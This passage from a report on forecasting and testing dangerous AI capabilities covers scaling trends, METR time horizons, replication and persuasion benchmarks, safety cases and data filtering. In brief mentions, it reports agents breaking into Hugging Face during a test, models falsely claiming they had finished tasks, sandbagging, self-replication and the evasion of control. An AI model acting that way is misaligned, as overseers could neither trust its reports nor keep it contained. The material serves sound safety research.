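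The calculation also shows why OpenAI used logarithms. Since ln(*p*^32) = 32 ln *p*, the logarithm of success at the whole task is proportional to the logarithm of success at one step, so the jump disappears on a logarithmic scale. But low success rates are hard to measure. At 0.80 per step, the system succeeds about once in 1,300 attempts, so an evaluator who runs 100 attempts will most likely see only failures and have nothing to extrapolate from.

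Real tasks differ from this one in ways that can make the rise steeper. Suppose a new model starts to notice and correct half its mistakes, perhaps because of one modest change in training. Its success rate rises from 90 to 95 per cent on each step, and from 3 to 19 per cent on the whole task.

Whether a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly depends on the probability it gives each wrong answer as well as the right one. In a later paper, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) traced much of the difficulty of predicting multiple-choice scores to the wrong answers. A model that gives the right option a probability of 0.30 answers correctly if the other three get 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20, but wrongly if they get 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10.

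### Making the jump easier to see coming

Researchers can get more data by using models that other people have already trained. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected the scores of about 100 public models on standard tests. A few factors explained nearly all the differences in scores between models. Within each family of models, these factors rose steadily with the logarithm of compute, though the same amount of compute produced much higher values in some families than in others.

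Ruan and colleagues then fitted an S-shaped curve from the factors to harder tasks, including some on Wei and colleagues' list. They used only models trained with less than about 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, the compute used to train the small model Llama 2 7B, and the curve correctly predicted where larger models' performance would rise sharply. They could also predict GPT-4's performance as an *agent*, a system that acts in many steps, from weaker models' results. However, these predictions depend heavily on the assumed S-shape. A curve fitted only to the bottom of the S is very uncertain, so the method needs some models that have at least begun to succeed at the task.

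*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) deals with predicting an ability from models that do not yet show it. The researchers gave small models extra training on examples of the task, which makes the ability appear in less capable models, and in even weaker ones as the number of examples grows. They measured how the point of appearance moved with the number of examples, then extended the relation back to almost none to estimate when the ability would appear in an ordinary large model. On four language and reasoning tests, the method could in the best cases predict an ability in models trained with up to four times as much compute as the small ones.

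A fourfold range is short but useful, because a developer could check before each fourfold increase. The method needs examples of the task, which exist for school mathematics and known software flaws. However, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out about a related proposal that nobody can train a model on examples of an attack that no human has discovered.

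In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested six forecasting methods on past data from 38 models. They chose one that predicts a model's general rating from its release date, and then its success at a task from that rating. They forecast that by the beginning of 2026 the best agents would solve 87 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, while agents developed with little effort at elicitation would solve 54 per cent. Anthropic reported about 81 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. An error of about six points is good for a forecast made most of a year ahead, and the 33-point gap between the two forecasts shows how much the result depends on elicitation.

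A different problem arises when a finished model does something very rarely. A company may test the model on a few thousand questions and then let the public ask it billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability of a harmful response to each test question and track how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of questions. In their statistical model, −ln of the highest probability falls as a power of the number of questions.

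Suppose the worst of 100 questions has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful response, and the worst of 10,000 has a 1 in 100 chance. The logarithm of the probability has halved with a hundredfold increase in questions. If another hundredfold increase halves it again, the worst of a million questions has a 1 in 10 chance. Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts for up to a thousandfold more questions, on behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemistry, and most forecasts of the worst question's probability were correct to within a factor of ten. The method only forecasts how the same model will behave with more use, so a stronger model would need new measurements.

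### How often the conversion works

These successes could make prediction look more reliable than it is, since researchers tend to publish the tasks where it worked. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed earlier data on 46 tasks and found that performance followed a simple, predictable trend in only 18 of them (39 per cent). In the rest, performance got worse with scale, went up and down, jumped, or showed no clear trend. Apparently harmless changes to the experiment, such as measuring loss on a different text, could change the trend completely.

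Other researchers get better results by holding more conditions fixed. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites work by Krajewski and colleagues (2025), in which success often follows a simple power law in compute when everything else stays fixed. This helps developers, who can hold the method fixed, but a regulator watching many developers cannot do so. The same paper describes large differences between models trained with similar compute, with much of the variation due to training that developers add afterwards. It therefore estimates what the best models, rather than typical ones, can do at a given amount of compute. A regulator would also want to know what the best models can do.

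In 2026, researchers were still working on how to predict a model's capabilities from its perplexity. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* calls reliable prediction of task success an open challenge because tasks scale in such different ways. Late that year, according to *AI #197*, OpenAI published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested that this measure could help the industry pace its progress. Perplexity is sensible to publish because it follows a smooth scaling law, but a regulator with the whole series would still have to guess what each improvement lets a model do.

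### Measuring ability in human time

METR's *time horizon* avoids loss altogether and follows a trend in success itself. It has become the most public test of whether such trends can predict anything. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, define a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR times skilled people on each task, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve of the same form as the Elo formula, with the task as the opponent:

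P(success) = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the horizon and *β* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

If *β* is 1, a model with a horizon of 16 hours succeeds 80 per cent of the time at 4-hour tasks, 99 per cent of the time at tasks of about ten minutes, and 9 per cent of the time at 160-hour tasks. The horizon is therefore a poor guide to what a company can safely delegate, and it is not an upper limit on what a persistent attacker could achieve.

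The numbers have risen fast. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The original paper found that they doubled about every seven months. Using a revised set of tasks, METR (2026) found the same rate for the whole series since 2019, but a much faster one for recent models. The table extends each rate for two years from Opus 4.6.

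| Models used for the trend | Doubling time | Growth in two years | Horizon in February 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All since 2019 | 196 days | 13 times | 4 working weeks |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 48 times | 14 working weeks |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 295 times | nearly 2 working years |

All three trends fit the data they come from. A regulator has to choose between them, and METR's measurements can't make the choice.

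METR then ran short of tasks hard enough to measure newer models. To measure a horizon, it needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had, and its estimated horizon of 12 hours had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR wrote that the staff meant it when they called the measurement extremely noisy. In May 2026, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model, had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and said that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable with its existing tasks.

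In November, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which cover much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. Relaying a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months.

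This allows a rough check of the three trends. Astra came out seven months after Opus 4.6. Starting from 12 hours for Opus 4.6, the trends predict 25, 36 and 62 hours for Astra. The middle prediction is closest to a working week of about 40 hours, but this is very weak evidence against the other two trends, because the starting point could be anywhere between 5 and 66 hours and Astra was measured on a different set of tasks.

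### What a longer horizon means

Even an exact time horizon would be hard to interpret, because the time a task takes a human is an uneven measure of its difficulty for an AI. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly more difficult for the models. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Most of the rise from GPT-4 to o1 was within the 2-to-30-minute range, so it probably exaggerates how much the models improved.

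The human times are uncertain too. METR averages only the successful attempts and has to estimate the time for tasks that no tester completed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed attempts would raise them by 28 to 47 per cent. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, because an error that changes all horizons by the same factor does not affect it. It would change if METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, but METR has not published the data to test this.

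Critics object more strongly to the tasks. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that they are so contrived that the results are almost no guide to real work. Computers score the tasks, mistakes have consequences in few of them, and none involves dealing with other agents. METR lists these differences itself. In its November update it added tasks that need judgement, and the models did badly at them. For example, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

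*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses companies' records of their own work to estimate the 80 per cent horizon on real tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates in the style of METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. The essay also finds that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the chart would predict, and concludes that forecasts based on the chart are badly misleading.

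The level is clearly lower on real work. It is less clear whether the growth rate is lower too, because figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* suggest it is not. Between March and October, its agents' success rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. In both months, doubling the length of a task lowered success by about ten points. A gain of 22 or 23 points therefore corresponds to roughly two doublings of task length in seven months, which is about METR's rate.

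Both findings can be true if agents are getting much better at long tasks while still failing a persistent share of short ones. Success also varied by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. The 80 per cent figure matters more to someone who wants to replace an employee, while the growth in long tasks matters more to someone worried about an attack that has to work only once. METR's trend seems to have predicted that growth fairly well.

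### Trends that missed

Some extrapolations have already proved too high, and others too low. The AI 2027 scenario, which a group of forecasters published in 2025, projected that by late 2026 AI systems would complete software tasks that take people months. On METR's scale, they had reached tasks that take people about a week.

A forecast of a related quantity erred the other way and was too low. Models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets overseers read it. *Think Fast*, a study with data up to April 2026, measured how long a task models can do without writing out any reasoning. Its median forecast was that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used the same tasks and puts Astra's horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, probably at 15 to 40 minutes. Models had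 therefore probably reached the level forecast for the end of the decade in 2026. The estimate is imprecise because Astra could do nearly all the tasks. For oversight, an underestimate is worse than an overestimate, because regulators who relied on this forecast would have expected to have years to prepare.

The conditions behind a trend can also change while people are extending it. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes about 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. At twice the earlier rate, someone who extended the old trend from October 2025 would have predicted only half of the following year's progress.

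Outsiders can't check the estimate properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. So companies have a commercial reason to keep secret the data that would best reveal a change in the trend.

### Whether the warning comes in time

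Under their safety policies, companies test for *precursor capabilities*, weaker abilities that should appear before a dangerous one, and plan to stop or add protection when they find them. This is less demanding than predicting when each dangerous ability will appear. The plan works if companies can detect the precursor early enough to act before the dangerous ability appears.

The 32-step task is a favourable case. An 8-step task of the same kind can serve as the precursor, and the success rate on the long task is the fourth power of the rate on the short one. If testers issue a warning when the system completes the short task half the time, it completes the long one only 6 per cent of the time. If they wait until it completes the short task 80 per cent of the time, it already completes the long one 41 per cent of the time.

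In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) doubt that anyone can count on such a gap. The dangerous ability may not depend on the precursor, or a single improvement may produce both at once, as with the model that learned to correct its own mistakes. Evaluators would also have to track every change in data, design and training method, and when the paper was written they had no record of accurate forecasts. A limited record has since begun to form, including the close forecast for SWE-bench and the inaccurate one for unwritten reasoning.

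The length of the gap depends on how fast the time horizon grows. If protection has to be ready before the time horizon doubles twice from the level at which tests raise the alarm, the developer has about 13 months at 196 days per doubling, but less than six at 89 days. A developer that trains for several months and tests only the finished model could use up most of the shorter period in a single run, and Barnett and Thiergart warn that training and internal use may themselves be dangerous if a system is misaligned and capable enough. Developers therefore need to test often enough for the fastest trend that fits the data, even if a slower one seems more likely.

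## Testing the parts of a dangerous capability separately

Nobody can safely test prepotence as a whole, so evaluators describe a route to catastrophe, list the abilities a system would need to follow it, and test each ability with a separate harmless task. A system that lacks even one of these abilities can't take that route.

### From a catastrophe to a list of abilities

Safety engineers do something similar with *fault trees*, diagrams that trace an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Suppose a disaster has two possible routes. One requires abilities A, B and C, and the other requires A and D. A system can then cause the disaster only if it has

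(A and B and C) or (A and D).

Evaluators who can test only one ability should choose A, because a system without A has no route, while a system without B could still use A and D.

In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published a study that derives such a list for human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician. They started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They examined only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try.

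They examined nuclear war, engineered pathogens and climate change. They thought some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads. Pathogens were a plausible threat, but a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. An AI would therefore have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, but industrial production of much more powerful greenhouse gases could leave humans with nowhere to live.

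From these scenarios the team derived four requirements:

- the AI has the objective of causing extinction;
- it controls the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants;
- it can persuade people to help, and hide what it is doing for long enough;
- it can carry on without people, because it would still have work to do after society began to collapse.

The team concluded that an attempt at extinction would fail if the AI lacked any one of the four. Researchers can hardly ever support a claim about necessary conditions by direct experiment, and the team reached this one without building anything. But the conclusion is only as reliable as the scenarios it rests on. The RAND report, as quoted in The Sociable, says that extinction would require intent in the three scenarios it examined. Critch and Krueger worry about a different case, in which automated industry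 could end humanity without having that as its objective, by making the planet uninhabitable as it expands.

Capability tests also cannot detect an objective, because an objective is not an ability. The other three requirements are easier to test, and evaluators have made a fair start on measuring persuasion and the ability to operate without human support.

The safest way to test the parts would be to give each test to a different system, so that no system had every ability. Researchers can do this with narrow programs, but companies build general-purpose models, and the same model usually takes all the tests. As it passes more of them, its evaluators depend less on its weaknesses for safety and more on the environment that contains it. Even a test of one ability can do harm. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test that measured only how well they could attack software.

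### Replication

Critch and Krueger think a system could become prepotent through replication speed alone. The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (2025) divides replication into parts and tests them separately. The institute, a UK government body that evaluates frontier models, used a modified fault tree to identify four things a system would have to do to replicate across the internet:

- obtain its *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model;
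- obtain money or computing power to run new copies;
- install working copies on other machines;
- keep its access to those machines and avoid coming back under human control.

The institute broke these down further into 20 evaluations, with 65 tasks by one of its counts and 86 by another. Models attempted the tasks in a closed environment, with simulated versions of outside services such as payment processors where possible. No task required a model to do everything from start to finish.

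None of the seven models tested could do all the parts. The best model was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 evaluations, and on 9 of the 20 in their hardest versions. If attempts are independent, a model can meet that standard by succeeding about 7 per cent of the time. The standard is lenient, but it makes sense for a system that could keep trying. The models were good at renting computers and handling payments. They were worse at setting up copies that would last, and they failed completely at an identity check like the ones banks use.

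The AI Security Institute later tracked results on 11 of the 20 evaluations. The success rate rose from less than 5 per cent for the best model of early 2023 to more than 60 per cent for two models of summer 2025. These two models were still better at obtaining money and computers than at installing copies of themselves and keeping the copies running.

According to the AI Security Institute, a model that can't do all the tasks probably can't replicate by itself, but one that can do them all might still be unable to. The tasks are simplified, and in a real attempt the model would have to complete them in sequence without anyone noticing. The institute adds in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that even a perfect score would not show that a model would try to replicate.

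### Joining the parts

A system may be able to do the parts of a dangerous task but not combine them. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) report that models that are small by current standards (30 billion parameters or fewer) can complete many of the individual steps of replication but make mistakes when combining them. In the same simplified tests, GLM-5.2 and stronger models could do the whole sequence. Zhou and Freeman, who work at Anthropic, expect small models to catch up by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

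According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), critics object that the results do not show self-replication because the experiments were simplified and the model in control ran elsewhere. If that model did not copy itself, the experiments showed that it could carry out the steps, but not that what it produced could spread without it.

The security group Palisade Research tested the whole sequence on real machines. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that the success rate of frontier models rose from 6 to 81 per cent within a year. Models whose developers keep the weights private could not copy themselves, so they installed copies of a freely available model instead. The rise is good evidence that models have become much better at carrying out the steps together. But the machines had weak defences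 and Palisade told the agents which ones to target, so 81 per cent is a poor estimate of how often models would succeed in the real world.

Evaluators can often see models getting better at joining steps before any model completes a task. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber and Autonomous Systems* lists a test of seven models on two simulated networks, each of which requires a long sequence of actions. On the 32-step network, the average number of steps completed rose before any model finished. This is what we should expect on a long task. A system that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time, and stops at its first mistake, completes four steps on average. At 90 per cent it completes nearly nine, but it still finishes all 32 in only 3 per cent of attempts.

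An average can also hide one step that stops every model. In an earlier simulated network with nine stages, models got better at the easiest of the first three, while success on the next two stayed low. If a single hard step blocks all progress, a model that learns that step may suddenly complete much more of the task, and this jump would be hard to predict from the earlier averages.

### Persuasion

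Replication tests use simplified surroundings because testing in real ones would be dangerous. But researchers can test persuasion on real people, as long as they choose something harmless to persuade them of. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four such experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI or human persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included members of the public, the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies, the researchers paid them to prepare, and the most persuasive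 could win £1,000. For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back after about eight hours of coaching. During the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion compared with control group | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best tournament performers | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
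| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The best of 275 human persuaders was four points behind the AI's average. In another experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children.

The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much information it can deliver. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. So a regulator can't treat persuasiveness as a fixed property of a model, because the same model is much more persuasive when it can write quickly. The result is also direct evidence on one of Critch and Krueger's questions, how processing speed affects a contest.

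A shift of about 13 points on a policy question is far less than a system would need to make nations give up control of their resources. Nobody was arguing the other side in these conversations, and the AI didn't have to hide a plan, which RAND's list requires. But the experiments measured the effect of one conversation, and a company can run thousands of copies of a model at once. The results show that AI has passed human experts at one component of social manipulation in writing, but not how much persuasion would be enough for prepotence.

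### The argument from inability

Developers can use component tests as evidence in a safety case. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, whose authors include Krueger, call the relevant argument an *inability argument*. In its simplest form it goes:

1. The harm requires ability A.
2. If the system had A, good tests would reveal it.
3. The tests did not reveal it.
4. So the system can't yet cause the harm.

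The conclusion follows if the premises are true, and the argument doesn't depend on the system's intentions. Clymer and colleagues think it can justify a lot of confidence in weak systems, but they expect it to stop working as systems become more useful, since a system that could do half of all intellectual work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too.

Dangerous abilities are often too risky to test directly, so evaluators use a *proxy task*, a harmless task that a system with the dangerous ability should also be able to do. The proxy can be much easier than the dangerous task, because a system that fails the easy task presumably can't do the hard one. Once systems pass it, evaluators need a harder proxy. For example, all the frontier models the AI Security Institute tests now outperform human experts on written questions about fixing problems in biology experiments, and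 researchers have moved on to trials in real laboratories.

The premise that the harm requires A can be false if evaluators have overlooked a way to cause the harm without A. They can't list every strategy that a clever user or a capable system might think of. Clymer and colleagues ask only that the *red team*, the people who look for dangerous strategies on the developer's behalf, be good enough at finding them compared with those who might use them. That is easier to show for ordinary criminals than for a system that plans better than the red team, because such a system could think of strategies missing from a list the red team judged complete.

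Even if evaluators have listed the route a system would take, the system may have a substitute for one of the skills on it. The models in RepliBench failed the identity check, but the institute noted that people could help them get access to the financial system. A system doesn't need to pass the check if it can persuade or pay someone to take it. A system whose weights anyone can download also doesn't need to get them out of a company's servers. In Palisade's test, the models with private weights used another model's weights instead. Evaluators can partly deal with this by listing what a system has to obtain, such as access to money, rather than one skill for obtaining it. They then have to test many ways of getting the same thing, including help from people, which is harder to simulate.

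The premise about good tests depends on elicitation, which means drawing out what a model can do. Models usually work inside *scaffolding*, software that gives them tools and instructions, and better scaffolding can reveal abilities that were already there. In two weeks, the AI Security Institute improved one leading model's scaffolding and raised its success on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points. The improved version also needed only about 13 per cent as much text as the original to reach a 25 per cent success rate. Users who keep working on scaffolding for a year after a model's release will probably find more abilities than evaluators did in a few weeks.

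To find hidden abilities, Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers train the model further on examples of people doing the proxy task. If the model still fails, they consider this strong evidence that it can't do the task, at least not in the way the people did it. The test could still miss an ability if the model has a different method of its own, if there are too few examples, if the training goes wrong for technical reasons, or if the system is advanced enough to resist the training. Clymer and colleagues admit that nobody understands well when this kind of training is reliable.

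Models sometimes fail tests for reasons other than a lack of ability. In RepliBench, some models claimed to have finished tasks they had not started, some refused after noticing that the environment was simulated, and some skipped parts that seemed unethical. The institute had not found any model deliberately underperforming in its tests, but it confirmed that models can do so subtly when told to.

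Even moderately good tests leave a lot of doubt. Suppose evaluators think there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has A, and their tests would detect it nine times out of ten. If the tests find nothing, that chance falls to 2.4 per cent. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1 per cent as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe. To lower the chance that the model has A to that level, the tests would have to miss A no more than about once in 250 times. This is stricter than necessary, because a model with A might never cause a catastrophe. But evaluators rarely know how often their tests miss an ability, so they usually can't show that the tests meet even a much looser standard.

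Finally, the conclusion may not stay true. A system may learn after deployment, and if its developer publishes the weights, anyone can train it further. Clymer and colleagues therefore want developers either to monitor the system's abilities and withdraw it if those abilities grow, or to show that it is far enough from danger that later improvements would not make it dangerous. The first option works only while the weights are secure.

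### Abilities spread over several systems

An inability argument can be sound for each system separately but fail for the systems combined. In Critch and Krueger's example, Group A's system becomes prepotent only by using Group B's algorithm. Each group could correctly argue that its own product is unable to cause a catastrophe, but neither argument would cover the two products used together.

RAND's list has a related weakness. According to the passages in The Sociable, the study accepts that a capable adversary might use several methods at once, and that a pathogen might then not have to be as lethal as one used alone. If each method has to cause less of the harm, the abilities that each scenario requires by itself are no longer strictly necessary.

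In Clymer and colleagues' framework, a developer first argues that each part of its deployment is safe, where a part might be one model and the program that monitors it. The developer then looks for ways the parts could cause harm together. This analysis covers only one developer's products, so it would miss a case like Group A's and Group B's.

Nobody can test all the combinations, because a hundred publicly available systems form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. A regulator could keep one list of the abilities a route requires and mark each one when any available system demonstrates it, which would take much less work. When every ability has a mark, the regulator treats the route as possibly open, even if no single system has them all. Group A's system and Group B's algorithm would together complete the list.

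This would produce false alarms, because separate abilities don't always combine, as Zhou and Freeman's tests of small models show. The regulator could respond by testing the most likely combinations instead of imposing limits immediately. But the list would not help with an ability nobody had thought to include, and a developer that kept its results secret would leave gaps in it.

### Precursors and safety margins

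Evaluators can make up for some of these weaknesses by raising the alarm early, when a system shows a precursor capability or can do an easier version of the dangerous task. The distance between this point and the dangerous capability is called the safety margin. Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring it by testing the system on increasingly hard versions of the task.

The margin has to cover everything that could go wrong between the test and the harm. Suppose a dangerous task would take a human expert 32 hours. Evaluators think that, because of weak elicitation, a system might be able to do tasks twice as long as their tests show. Better scaffolding could double that length, and the next model could quadruple it before anyone tests that model. Together these could multiply the length by 16, so the alarm has to go off when a system can do a two-hour version of the task. Many useful and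 harmless models would set it off. A developer with better elicitation or more frequent tests could justify a smaller margin and would be interrupted less often.

The replication tests partly support Barnett and Thiergart's doubt that a dangerous ability has to depend on its precursor. In 2025, someone might reasonably have chosen the identity check as a precursor, since every model failed it. But the agents in Palisade's test took over machines directly and didn't need a bank account, so a regulator waiting for models to pass the check would have had no warning. Running a working copy of a model on another machine is a better precursor because replication requires it.

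The same tests give some evidence against Barnett and Thiergart's other worry, that the precursor and the dangerous ability might arrive together. Small models could do many of the separate steps before they could join them. Large models could join the steps before small models could, which gives warning of what small models may do later. The gap in this case is only a few months, though, if Zhou and Freeman are right.

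### How gaps in testing delay the warning

Whether a margin is big enough also depends on how many good tests evaluators have, and at what levels of danger. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a simple mathematical model of this. It makes these assumptions:

- Danger lies on a single scale, and evaluators can order their tests by the level of danger each can detect.
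- Tests never report a level that the system hasn't reached.
- At each level *u*, the tests have a sensitivity *r*(*u*), which is the rate at which they detect a system that can reach that level.
- Evaluators take the highest level detected as their estimate, *ŷ*.

The estimate is a lower bound, because the system can do at least what it has been seen to do. If the system's true level is *y*ₜ, the estimate can be *y* or lower only if every test between *y* and *y*ₜ misses. The chances of missing multiply together, which gives

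P(*ŷ* ≤ *y*) = exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *y* to *y*ₜ.

If the sensitivity is *k* at every level, the chance that the estimate is more than *d* levels too low is e^(−*kd*). The average shortfall is about 1/*k* levels, except near the bottom of the scale. With a sensitivity of 2, the estimate is half a level too low on average, and with a sensitivity of 0.5, it is two levels too low.

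Bova and colleagues illustrate this with a scale from 0 to 10 and a danger threshold at 5. The table shows what happens as AI systems advance from 5 to 10 under different testing programmes. The delay is the average number of levels AI advances past the threshold before a test detects the crossing, counting only the cases in which a test does.

| Sensitivity below level 6 | Sensitivity above level 6 | Chance that no test notices | Average delay if one does |
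|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | less than 0.01% | 0.5 levels |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 8% | 1.6 levels |
| 2 | 0.1 | 9% | 0.5 levels |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 41% | 1.3 levels |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.03% | 1.4 levels |

The sensitivities are invented, but the comparisons are useful. When evaluators have few tests above level 6, good tests just above the threshold still catch most systems, while mediocre ones miss 41 per cent. The average delay can be misleading because it leaves out the systems that nobody notices. This is why it is shorter in the fourth row than in the second, even though the fourth row's tests are worse.

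In the last row, evaluators have concentrated on extreme dangers. They will almost certainly notice the crossing eventually, but by then AI will typically be well past the threshold. They also have little idea beforehand how close AI is to the threshold. If they had no tests between levels 4 and 7, they could not notice the crossing until AI was two levels past the threshold, however good the tests above 7 were. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing effort between tests near the current frontier and tests for much more severe dangers.

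The same formula gives the safety margin needed. Suppose level 5 is dangerous and evaluators want a 95 per cent chance of an alarm before any system gets there. They need a margin *m* for which e^(−*km*) is 0.05, so *m* is about 3/*k*. With a sensitivity of 2, they should set the alarm 1.5 levels below the danger, at level 3.5. With a sensitivity of 0.5, they would need a margin of six levels. That would put the alarm below the bottom of the scale, so lowering the threshold can't make up for tests this poor.

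Bova and colleagues say that real evaluators would usually find it hard to estimate the sensitivity of their tests accurately. Sensitivity may also fall just when it matters, because competition leaves companies with less time to build tests for the next level of danger, and people rushing to meet a deadline may dismiss a true warning as a false alarm. A single scale of danger also can't represent two systems that are dangerous only together.

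The multiplication is probably the most questionable step in the formula, because it assumes that separate tests miss for separate reasons. A system that recognises tests and fails them on purpose would defeat many at once. If there is a 10 per cent chance that a system is doing this successfully, evaluators have at least a 10 per cent chance of missing the threshold, however many tests they add.

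## Adding or removing one ingredient in a small model

Evaluators can test a finished system thoroughly and still not know which part of its training gave it a dangerous ability. Researchers can find out by training two small models in the same way except for one ingredient, such as a body of text or a period of extra training, and comparing the results. Removing an ingredient tests whether the ability requires it, while adding one tests whether it is enough to produce the ability.

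| Experiment | Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the ingredient | The ability disappears | It is necessary in this recipe |
| Remove the ingredient | The ability remains | It is not necessary |
| Add the ingredient | The ability appears | It is sufficient in this recipe |
| Add the ingredient | The ability does not appear | It is not sufficient in this recipe |

The words "in this recipe" are there because other developers may use other methods. The second row doesn't need them because a single counterexample refutes the claim that an ingredient is necessary.

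Removing one ingredient at a time can mislead researchers when either of two ingredients would be enough. Suppose a model can learn a fact from either a textbook or a set of research papers. It still learns the fact if researchers remove only the textbook or only the papers. They have to remove both to see that the model needs at least one of them. They can't test every combination, because 20 ingredients allow more than a million.

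### Filtering out hazardous text

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether a language model must be trained on text about hazardous biology to answer questions about it. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One model got unfiltered text. For another, they removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list they had drawn from hazardous biology papers, about 8 per cent of all documents. They repeated some of the remaining documents so that both models got the same amount of training.

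They measured hazardous knowledge by proxy, with multiple-choice questions about harmless related facts. The original test was easy to game, since always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46 per cent, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version that doesn't show the model the options, and on it the filtered models did no better than chance. On tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one.

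The effect of filtering also lasted through up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of further training on hazardous biology text. Developers usually try to suppress hazardous knowledge after a model has learned it, and a few hundred steps of further training can typically bring it back. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the best of these older methods but did not weaken the effect of filtering. This is what one would expect if suppressed knowledge is still in the model, while a filtered model never acquired it.

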